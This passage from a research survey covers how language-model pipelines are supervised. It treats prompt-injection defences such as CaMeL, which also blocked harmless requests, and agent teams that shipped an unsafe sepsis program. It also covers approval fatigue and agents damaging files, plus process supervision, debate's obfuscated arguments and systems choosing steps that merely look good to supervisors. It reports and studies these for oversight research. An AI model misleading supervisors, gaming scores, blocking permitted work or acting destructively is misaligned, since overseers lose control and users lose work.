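$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path". The check therefore covers any branch that untrusted text could select, even if a particular run never takes it. If a rule fails, the model checker returns a path that breaks it, and the privileged model uses a description of that path to try to repair the program.

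Nikolaou and colleagues could use this method to fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for tools with side effects. Most of the other six depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who can read a shared file at that moment.

The method can also enforce rules about a whole sequence of actions, which CaMeL's own checks can't easily express because they apply to one tool call at a time. For an assistant that handles security alerts, one rule requires it to confirm which computer is affected before disconnecting it, and another requires it to resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe programs, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this result because they had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

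### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL makes assistants considerably less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 tasks in which one agent delegates to four specialised ones. When every agent used CaMeL, the share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had turned the policies off, so the loss came from the separation alone. CaMeL's privileged model has to write code to handle tool output it has never seen, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output before deciding how to handle it. To make this workable, the researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format.

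Garby and colleagues report that turning on the policies also halved the number of tasks that CaMeL completed in a set of banking tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 ordinary tasks, without attacks, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49. Both CaMeL and CaMeLoT blocked another 17 for breaking a policy, although the user had asked for nothing harmful.

In tests by the developers of a rival system, *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The developers had adapted CaMeL's published code to their own setup, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. CaMeL also runs slowly, which *ToolFence* (2026) attributes to the time needed to write the program, rewrite it after errors, and make extra calls to the quarantined model.

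How much CaMeL improves security depends on the model. In 949 attacked runs per model, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that drop came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, have succeeded against every leading model researchers have tested. The best reason to accept CaMeL's drawbacks is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

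Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison worries that users will approve requests automatically if the system interrupts them too often, in which case the final check on Bob's address would provide little protection.

### Recursive language models

In a recursive language model, nobody writes a full program in advance. The design deals with inputs that are too long for one prompt, or so long that a model handles them badly. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store the input as a variable in a programming session and let the model explore it with code:

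```
store the input as a variable
tell the model how long it is and how it begins
repeat:
    the model writes some code
    the session runs it      # the code can call a model on parts of the input
    the model receives the start of whatever the code printed
until the code sets a final answer
```

In one task, the model gets a long list of unlabeled questions and must count how many belong to each category. It can write a loop that splits the list into pieces, calls a model to label the questions in each piece, and adds up the results. A few lines of code can therefore launch very many calls.

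The *recursion depth* limits how far this can go. At depth 0 the code can't call a model at all. At depth 1 it can make ordinary model calls, and at greater depths the models it calls can open programming sessions of their own. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini for the inner calls, and an open model, Qwen3-Coder. The table shows scores out of 100:

| Model | Questions about code | Search in 1,000 documents | Labelling a list | Comparing pairs in a list |
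|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

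Both models scored zero on the document search because the documents, at 6 to 11 million tokens, didn't fit in a prompt. Most of the improvement there came from storing the text outside the prompt, since GPT-5 reached 88.0 without any inner calls. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 with GPT-5 when it had the documents in a file. Inner calls helped GPT-5 more on the two list tasks, where the answer depends on nearly every line. Without inner calls, Qwen3-Coder had to fall back on keyword rules for such tasks.

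Letting the model choose how to split a problem can also lower its accuracy. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% as a recursive language model, and 65.6% as a recursive language model given hints on how to split the problems. In computer science, however, it solved 40.4% alone, 11.0% when it chose the split itself, and 46.0% with the hints. The pattern was the same in mathematics. A developer's knowledge of how to divide the work was still valuable, as it was in Ought's paper-reading pipelines.

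### Does deeper recursion help?

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tests with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that deeper recursion usually lowered accuracy:

| Model and task | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, finding one item | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Kimi, finding one item | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| DeepSeek, labelling a list | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
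| Kimi, labelling a list | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

Each figure comes from a single run of 20 questions, so Kimi's drop from 60% to 55% amounts to one question. DeepSeek scored zero because it wrote the answers it had found as long explanations instead of in the required format, so its jump to 42.1% doesn't measure better reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues' larger tests suggest that the effect of depth varies by model. GPT-5 mostly benefited from more depth, while Qwen3-Coder often did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's results to its frequent coding mistakes, which deeper recursion passes on to the inner sessions. Depth had a clearer effect on Wang's timings than on the accuracy figures. On the task of finding one item, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds per question on its own, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2.

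One of Wang's examples shows that a recursive language model can still ignore its input. Asked for the "special magic numbers" in a text, DeepSeek gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126), which it had learned in training, instead of the ones hidden in the text. Unlike Selection-Inference, a recursive language model has no code that makes it take its premises from the context.

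### Isolation and unfamiliar problems

Giving each subproblem its own context may also help a model learn a more general rule, because the model can't see irrelevant text. Yang, Li and colleagues tested this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) by training small networks to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, in which one function's result feeds into the next. One network learned from the whole record of each calculation, as in chain of thought. The other learned from the same calculations but saw only the subproblem it was working on, and passed only the answer back to the larger problem.

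Let $x$ be the full record and $\Pi(x)$ the part that the network sees. If the network's next output is $f(x) = g(\Pi(x))$, then

$$\Pi(x) = \Pi(x') \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x')$$

Changing the rest of the record can't change the output. Chain of thought has no such protection, because the network takes the whole record as input and $\Pi(x)$ is $x$.

Both networks were almost perfect on calculations no longer than those in training. On longer ones, the results were very different:

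| Length, as a multiple of the training limit | Isolated subproblems | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2–2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The answers were remainders after division by 10, so 10% is roughly what random guessing would achieve.

To find out what had gone wrong, Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one test, a number from deep inside the calculation always matched the final answer during training but not afterwards. The chain-of-thought network copied that number 92.7% of the time and got 7.0% of the answers right. The isolated network had no access to the number when it gave its answer, and got 87.3% right.

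This is good evidence that restricting what a model sees can change what it learns, as well as what a supervisor can verify. But the networks had only six layers, and they learned from examples in which someone had already divided each calculation correctly. Zhang and colleagues' system has to choose its own divisions and can pass misleading text to an inner call, so it may not benefit in the same way.

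### What a supervisor can know, and when

The three ways of writing a program leave a supervisor with different information:

| Who writes the program | Before the run | During the run | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer | Every step and what feeds into it | Which step is running, and its inputs | A record with the same layout every time |
| A model, once per request | Every possible action, but not the data | The data, with its sources | A record of a program that may be unique to that request |
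| A model, as it goes along | The available tools and any limits on their use | Each piece of code as the model writes it | A record of the steps and the order in which the model chose them |

If a developer writes the program, people can test it on many cases and fix the steps that keep failing, as Ought's staff did, before anyone relies on it. CaMeL produces a new program for every request, so the supervisor has to judge each one quickly or have software do it. CaMeLoT shows that software can do much of the judging if someone has written down the rules.

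A recursive language model gives a supervisor very little to check in advance. The supervisor could inspect each piece of code before it runs, but a harmless-looking loop may send thousands of passages to inner calls, and the model chooses its next step only after it has the results. Zhang and colleagues say that guardrails for these systems are largely unexplored and that the cost of inner calls can grow out of control.

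The record is also easy to misread, because the main model receives only the start of what its code prints and most intermediate results stay in variables. A supervisor who reads only the main model's conversation would miss those results, so the system has to save the variables and the inner calls too. Even a complete record wouldn't show why the model searched one part of the input and skipped another.

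### Workflows and agents in current use

Developers often call a fixed arrangement of steps a *workflow*, and a model that chooses its own next step an *agent*. Some products use both. Elicit, for example, has a fixed workflow for systematic reviews and an agent for more open questions. Peters-Gill and colleagues mention FORGE, a system for security work that runs five specialised agents in a fixed order. For programming, Zhang and colleagues compare their method with Claude Code and OpenCode, two widely used agents that choose their own steps.

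Agents have an advantage when the next step depends on the result of the last one. SecureClaw, which completed twice as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL, lets the model look at each result before choosing its next action. Some designs give up part of CaMeL's protection to make the approach practical. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL's separation to agents that operate a computer. It replaces the data policies with redundant checks and limits on how the program can use the quarantined model.

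Many current systems combine the two, with one agent choosing the subtasks and passing them to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe this arrangement as increasingly common. Each subtask often gets its own context. Yang and colleagues cite two examples, Anthropic's 2025 guide to managing agents' contexts and OpenAI's 2026 guide to handing work between agents. Separating the contexts keeps each one short, but an agent may then know little about the project beyond its own part.

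### When nobody checks the whole

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, measured what can go wrong when agents divide up a project. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to \$1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. The test had 100 patients, and reaching 95% required treating at least 27 patients with sepsis. Each treated patient cost \$4,000 and each of the others cost \$500, so the average would be at least \$1,445.

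A single agent did the whole job in one condition. In the other, a manager agent split it into eight parts and gave each to a different coder, and the coders couldn't talk to one another. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. The table shows how the team's program compared with the single agent's:

| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 |
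| Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 |

More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

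Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of members of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The explanation fits the news task less well, because there the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

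The researchers also tried to improve the teams. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole program's safety didn't reliably help either. A group chat helped some models, but making one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any part of it, worked better. The most reliable fix combined this safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. In the sepsis task, this combination raised the teams' scores by about 32 points on average. The document seems to have worked by making the coders more cautious, since it didn't make them test more.

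Isolated contexts have a drawback here that researchers won't see if they test each part separately. A coder that sees only one module can do exactly what the manager asked and still contribute to a program that misses patients. In a fixed workflow, the developer could require a test of the finished program instead of relying on an agent to run one. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't try this, and they tested only Claude models.

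## Where people can inspect, correct or stop these systems

An intervention point is a place in a pipeline where a person can inspect the work so far, or change or stop what happens next. When a model answers in a single call, a person can change the prompt or reject the answer, but can do little in between. A pipeline also has an intervention point between every two consecutive calls, because the program holds the output of one call before it builds the next prompt.

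### What a person can change, and what has to run again

The points are easiest to see in a loop that selects statements and draws conclusions from them:

| Intervention point | What the person sees | What they can change | What must run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Every statement the pipeline may use | Add, delete or correct a statement | All selections, since each selection call receives the context, and the steps that follow from them |
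| Selection | The statements picked for one step | Add or remove a premise | That step's inference, then any step that uses its conclusion |
| Inferred statement | One conclusion and its premises | Replace or delete the conclusion | Later steps that use it |
| Decision to stop | The latest conclusion and the verdict on whether it settles the question | Ask for another round, or end the run | Only the added rounds and the final answer |
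| Final answer | The answer and the steps behind it | Reject or overrule it | Nothing in the pipeline |
| Program | The order of the calls, their prompts and any fixed rules | Any of these | The whole run, and ideally a set of test cases |

The original Selection-Inference loop has no step for deciding when to stop. Creswell and Shanahan added one in a later version. Factored decomposition has no context to edit, but a person can edit its subquestions and subanswers. Changing the program is mostly a job for developers, who can compare its output with known answers, as Reppert and colleagues did. A user with a single new question usually has no known answer for comparison.

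How much work must be redone after a late correction depends on how the steps connect. In MAKER, every move starts from the position the previous one left. If someone found a wrong move at step 10,241 after the run had finished, the program would have to repeat the 1,038,334 steps after it. In factored decomposition, correcting one subanswer may require rerunning only the final call. Rerunning a program can't undo actions such as sending an email, so systems that act on the world need a check before the action, like CaMeL's policies.

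### Correcting the colour of Greg

Suppose that the story about Greg the lion also has a green lion and a swan. The context now contains seven statements: Brian is a lion, Brian is white, Lily is a lion, Lily is green, Julius is a swan, Julius is gray, and Greg is a lion. The question is still what colour Greg is. In this invented run, the program spends one round on the swan before it gets to Greg:

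| Round | Selection | Conclusion | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brian is a lion, Brian is white | Lions are often white | Some lions are white and some are green |
| 2 | Julius is a swan, Julius is gray | Swans are often gray | Unchanged |
| 3 | Lions are often white, Greg is a lion | Greg is white | Greg may be white or green |

The first conclusion is a faulty generalisation because the selection left out Lily. Readers can notice a one-sided selection like this only by comparing it with the context. Creswell and colleagues discuss a context with a white lion and a green one, and say that a reader could see which lion the model had used and decide whether to trust the answer. They also suggest replacing a wrong conclusion and rerunning the later steps.

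To make the correction properly, the person adds the two statements about Lily to the first selection and then replaces the conclusion. If they replaced only the conclusion, the new one wouldn't follow from the selected statements. After both changes, the program reruns the two calls in round 3 and keeps the rest.

Round 2 can stay because it doesn't use the faulty conclusion, directly or through another step. "Swans are often gray" has the same support as before. However, the selection call in round 2 had "lions are often white" in its prompt and might have picked other statements without it. Anyone who wants to know what the pipeline would have done with the right conclusion from the start has to rerun round 2 as well.

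Even after the correction, the 2022 program would return another unsupported answer. The facts don't settle Greg's colour, but the program takes the last word of the last conclusion as its answer, so it would return "green" from "Greg may be white or green". To prevent this, the person would also have to check the final answer, or the program would need a way to return "Unknown".

### Why editing a chain of thought guarantees less

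A person can edit a chain of thought too, by changing a sentence, deleting everything after it and having the model continue. If $Q$ is the original prompt, including all the facts, and $T'$ is the edited reasoning, the model draws the rest of its text from

$$p(\text{rest} \mid Q, T')$$

The facts about Brian are still in $Q$, so the model can write that Greg is white because Brian is, regardless of the edited sentence. In the pipeline, the inference call in round 3 receives only the statements selected for that step. Once the faulty generalisation is removed from the context, no later call can select it. The selection call could still pick the facts about Brian again and bring the generalisation back, but the record would show this as a new step.

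In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' corruption test, inserting mistakes into the reasoning also changed the final answer far more often with factored decomposition than with chain of thought. Genuine corrections might change the answer more often still, since a model should disregard mistakes.

### Do people do better with access to the steps?

In *AI Chains* (2021), Wu, Terry and Cai tested step-level control with 20 designers, linguists, engineers and analysts at a large software company. Each did one task twice using Google's LaMDA, once with a chain of calls and once with a plain text box. One task was to turn blunt feedback on a colleague's presentation into a friendly review. The chain's first call split the feedback into separate problems, the second suggested improvements for each, and the third combined everything into a paragraph. Participants could edit the prompts and any text passing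 between steps, and at the end they could also rearrange the chain.

The 20 participants rated their control at 6.2 out of 7 with the chain and 4.5 with the text box. Two judges who didn't know which method had produced which text preferred the chain's result in 85% and 80% of comparisons. With the text box, participants repeated the previous prompt in 51% of runs on average, hoping for a better result, compared with 36% with the chain. When they did make changes with the chain, they mostly refined the model's text instead of discarding it. But nine participants found the chain more complex, and four had trouble seeing how a change to one step would affect the final result.

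These were writing tasks with no hidden errors, and participants could judge the results by their own taste. The study is good evidence that intermediate steps help people steer a model towards what they want, but it didn't test whether people notice when a step is wrong.

Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) came closer to testing this in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*. They asked 50 people to predict whether a small model had answered each question correctly. The model was right on half of the 100 questions. For one question, it had to name the mother of the Texas businessman who co-founded a software company. The same model separately answered two subquestions, who the businessman was and who his mother was.

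| What people saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Question and answer | 58.2% |
| With subquestions added | 56.6% |
| With subquestions and their answers added | 63.5% |

Seeing the subanswers raised people's accuracy by only about five percentage points. Based on the published averages, people still accepted a little over half of the wrong answers when they saw the subanswers, compared with roughly two-thirds when they saw only the question and answer. The improvement also depended on good subquestions. With subquestions from three automatic systems, accuracy was between 53.1% and 58.3%. The model had not used the subanswers to reach its main answer, so they were evidence of its knowledge rather than a record of its reasoning.

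A larger study let people intervene at two points in an agent's work. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people supervise an assistant running GPT-3.5 on six simulated everyday tasks. The assistant first wrote a plan and then turned each step into an action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. The table shows how often the task ended correctly:

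| Task | Original plan | Neither | Edit plan | Approve actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Faulty | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay credit card | Faulty | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book TV repair | Faulty | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
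| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Many of the differences could be due to chance, but three are reasonably clear. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the program could turn each step into only one action. Nobody could complete the task without editing the plan, and few completed it even when they could edit. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the assistant often chose an unsuitable itinerary, which people could correct only if they checked the actions. In the alarm task, people who edited a correct plan often made it worse. Letting people intervene therefore helps when they can do so where the fault is, but it can do harm when there is no fault to fix.

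The participants were poor at recognising faulty plans. On each of the three tasks with a faulty plan, between 79% and 97% of those who couldn't edit the plan trusted it to work. Being able to edit the plan didn't reliably improve participants' judgement. He and colleagues think the plans were plausible enough to mislead people.

Making each step easier to check may not be enough either. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, designed solutions to school mathematics problems in which every step repeats the information needed to check it. Users could click on a step to see what it depends on. If they found a mistake, they could comment on that step, and the model would keep the earlier steps and redo the rest. In a test with 80 people, half of the solutions were wrong:

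| Measure | Self-contained steps | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions put right after feedback | 36% | 60% |

Only the differences in ratings, not those in performance, were statistically significant. The last row also covers only the 37 people who had recognised at least one wrong solution, so it is weak evidence that the new format does harm. People preferred the new format, but there is no sign that it helped them find mistakes. The self-contained solutions were about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out the benefit.

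### Approving without reading

When a program asks for approval at every step, people start to approve by habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test for carelessness, a research company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

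An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to justify making that check the default, and it doesn't say how often the check blocks harmless commands. The testers also weren't working on their own code, where they might have been more careful. Still, the fall during a session is hard to explain except as fatigue or habit.

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of single actions. This suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, although a plan also contains more to disagree with. But people can examine a plan and still trust a bad one, as participants in He and colleagues' study did.

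Approval requests often lack the information a reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative. A request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run. Sometimes the missing information is in another step, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Posting a summary online may look harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know that an earlier step read a confidential file.

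People who read the full record afterwards can still miss errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found, in three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, that people missed small but consequential errors in a long list of steps. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people who could not verify an answer themselves. Showing them the model's reasoning made them more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

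An orderly record can therefore cause more over-trust than a bare answer, because the order itself is persuasive. None of these studies tested a pipeline like Selection-Inference, which guarantees that its premises are quoted accurately. With that guarantee, readers should have more attention left for the conclusions, but they could equally become less suspicious of them.

People do better when they only have to stop a system. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on websites designed to trick visitors into unwanted choices. In 14 of 16 tasks, supervision made them less likely to fall for the trick. They often ended the task because the agent had done something unexpected, even though they hadn't identified the trick. Stopping a run on suspicion is easier than correcting a step because the person doesn't need to know what the step should have been. However,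 it also ends some harmless runs early, and participants had to divide their attention between the agent's plan and its actions.

Designers can also make a system ask for human input less often. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, a tool that arranges a model's reasoning as a tree whose parts the user can edit, add to or delete. An early version paused for confirmation at every part, which demanded too much attention. The later version pauses only where the model needs clarification, for instance about the user's circumstances. Its 16 test users felt more in control and more confident in their decisions, but the decisions had no single right answer, so the study can't show whether that confidence was justified. This approach also depends on the model detecting where it needs help, so a confident mistake wouldn't trigger a pause.

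### How much reviewing is worth it

Suppose a pipeline answers 100 questions a day in ten steps each, 2% of the 1,000 steps are wrong, and a person needs 30 seconds to check a step. There are then 20 wrong steps a day. If the errors occur independently, about 18 of the 100 answers contain at least one.

The person could check everything, take a random sample, or check only what an automatic check flags. If the check flags a share $d$ of the wrong steps and a share $f$ of the right ones, the number of flagged steps among $N$, with an error rate of $e$, is

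$$n = N\,[\,e\,d + (1-e)\,f\,]$$

With $d = 0.89$, taken from Anthropic's test, and an assumed false-alarm rate of $f = 0.05$, the check flags about 67 steps, of which roughly 18 are wrong.

The person's attention also matters. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to some number of reviews and then gets steadily worse. With a limit of 50, the chance of catching a mistake at review number $\ell$ is

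$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - 50)\big)$$

This falls to 20% by the 90th review and stays there. If the wrong steps are spread evenly, the three strategies compare like this:

| Strategy | Steps read | Time | Wrong steps caught, constant attention | Wrong steps caught, Turan's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 8 h 20 min | 20 | 5.1 |
| Random sample | 67 | 34 min | 1.3 | 1.3 |
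| Flagged steps | 67 | 34 min | 17.8 | 17.0 |

When the reviewer tires, checking everything takes fifteen times as long as checking the flagged steps and catches less than a third as many mistakes. In Turan's own simulation of dangerous agent actions, also with a limit of 50, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer had to judge every action, and 22% got through when the reviewer judged 72% of actions. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue, not from measurements of people. Anthropic's testers got worse over a session, but they were far from perfect at the start.

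The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the check flagged 20% of the correct steps instead of 5%, the person would have to read about 214 steps. By Turan's formula, they would catch about 8 mistakes instead of 17. The missing false-alarm rate for Anthropic's check is therefore an important gap. Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points but that needed 39.2% and 29.6% human review to reach the same reliability.

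Flagging also does little good if the person approves the flagged steps without checking them. If reviewers caught mistakes at the same 17% rate as Anthropic's testers early in a session, they would catch about 3 of the 18 flagged mistakes. A warning that explains what looks wrong might get more attention than a routine request. If it doesn't, it may be safer for the program to block flagged steps automatically, though this would also block 49 correct ones.

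Mistakes that the check misses are even harder to catch. In Anthropic's test, the check let 116 dangerous commands through, and people caught only 6 of them. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged steps would be a fair way to look for such mistakes, but a slow one. In the example above, about 2 of the 933 unflagged steps are wrong, so a sample of 67 has only about a 15% chance of including one. A supervisor can estimate much sooner how often mistakes are missed by planting known ones, as Anthropic's study did with its dangerous commands, and counting how many the check and the reviewers catch. The estimate will be less accurate if the planted mistakes don't closely resemble real ones.

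## The argument that supervising steps is safer

In their 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought argued that developers should build AI systems around steps that people can judge, because such systems would be safer than ones trained only to get good final results. Reviewing intermediate steps takes time, however, and people often approve bad ones.

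### Process and outcome

Stuhlmüller and Byun place systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers adjust the whole system and keep whatever arrangement of its parts scores best on its final results. At the other end, people split the task into steps they understand and judge each step by whether it is the right thing to do. Most real systems fall in between.

One example is whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A process-based system would clarify the question, search for papers, and check each one for the type of trial, the people it studied and the risk of bias. It would then combine the papers that pass. A supervisor can tell whether the system was right to exclude a badly biased trial without knowing whether the supplements work. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before it flew because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying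 it.

The argument has four premises:

1. People can split important tasks into steps that they understand.
2. People can judge those steps without knowing how the final result will turn out.
3. If developers don't tune the parts together for a final score, the parts have less reason to exploit flaws in that score.
4. Systems built this way can perform well enough that people will choose them.

If all four hold, developers can supervise the steps of powerful systems and avoid relying on a flawed measure of results. Stuhlmüller and Byun worry that any such measure rewards results that seem good, which are not always good. A sufficiently capable system might raise its score more easily by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the job. They also see a more immediate benefit for training systems to give policy advice. People can judge the reasoning behind the advice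 today, but nobody can wait thirty years to see how a policy turned out before training the system.

### Factored cognition and externalized reasoning

The first premise restates *factored cognition*, the hypothesis that factored decomposition is named after. Stuhlmüller and Byun want short tasks that people can demonstrate or judge and that models can learn separately. The hypothesis is only about how problems can be solved, and it could be true even if nobody supervised the steps.

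Lanham proposed *externalized reasoning oversight* in August 2022. Researchers would have a language model think out loud and would search what it writes for deception, attempts to gain power and other reasoning that people would reject. They would need tests of whether the reasoning is authentic, meaning roughly that no objectionable reasoning could go unnoticed. They would also need models that pass those tests and a reliable way to oversee the text, such as a monitor that blocks an action when the reasoning behind it looks bad.

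Lanham's plan doesn't require a pipeline, and it leaves open whether developers may train a model on its final answers. Ought also wanted authentic reasoning, but hoped to get it by giving each step only part of the context and by not optimising the reasoning as a whole. Lanham mentioned that DeepMind's Selection-Inference might help, because dividing the reasoning among several prompts could make a long chain of motivated reasoning less likely. But even a short chain may be enough to bias the answer, since a single one-sided selection can determine it.

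### Can people understand the pieces?

Ought tested factored cognition with people before it used language models. In its relay experiments, for example, each programmer worked on a puzzle for a few minutes, then passed it to the next with written notes. These experiments explored how people could contribute to a problem without seeing all of it, but didn't establish that hard problems in general can be split this way. Ought's later pipelines for reading papers showed that splitting can work for a specific task, after developers have studied many failures and removed steps that made the results worse.

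Research on AI debate revealed a deeper problem. In a debate, two AI systems defend different answers in front of a human judge. If a claim is too complicated to judge directly, its defender breaks it into smaller claims and the opponent chooses which to challenge, so the judge has to assess only one small claim at a time. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of this method with people as debaters and judges. It reports that a dishonest debater can often produce an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. It calls this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* and offers no fix for it.

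Suppose a false conclusion depends on 200 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. If the debater has to pick a step at random, there is a 1 in 200 chance of finding the error. Otherwise, the judge sees a sound step, which appears to support the dishonest side. The judge can't distrust all long arguments, because some true conclusions also depend on 200 steps. People could therefore understand every step they look at and still accept a false conclusion.

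A short computation by an AI system may also become far too long when someone rewrites it in steps that a person can judge, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains. For example, if the new length were the cube of the original, a computation of 1,000 steps would become a billion steps long. Debate avoids writing out all of these steps by following only one path through them, but natural ways of doing so run into obfuscated arguments.

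Defenders of fixed pipelines can reply that the developer chooses the steps before the question is asked, so the model can't rearrange them to hide a particular error. In a debate, by contrast, an opponent chooses how to divide the problem. This reply works well for systematic reviews of medical research, where people have long agreed on the main steps. It is weaker for open-ended questions. Stuhlmüller and Byun themselves suggested that larger tasks might require the system to split the problem as it goes along. A model that writes its own subquestions, as in factored decomposition, could produce an obfuscated argument even if it had no tendency to deceive.

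### What a single step can hide

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, objects that each step a supervisor sees in a process-based system is itself the outcome of a process that nobody sees, although the name suggests that the process is visible. His example is a system whose task is to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distances. The system computes for a while and prints a first step, such as listing the possible technical approaches and what their parts cost, then computes again and prints the next step. The printed steps look like a sensible process, but the supervisor has no direct evidence of what happened between them.

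This matters most if there is a lot of hidden computation. Byrnes mainly criticises a version of process supervision described by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, in which the system is allowed to think for hours between steps as long as it can't affect the outside world. During those hours, it could work out how a supervisor would react to each possible step and choose the one that would look best. Byrnes notes that Stuhlmüller and Byun seem to rely instead on limiting how much hidden computation each step can contain.

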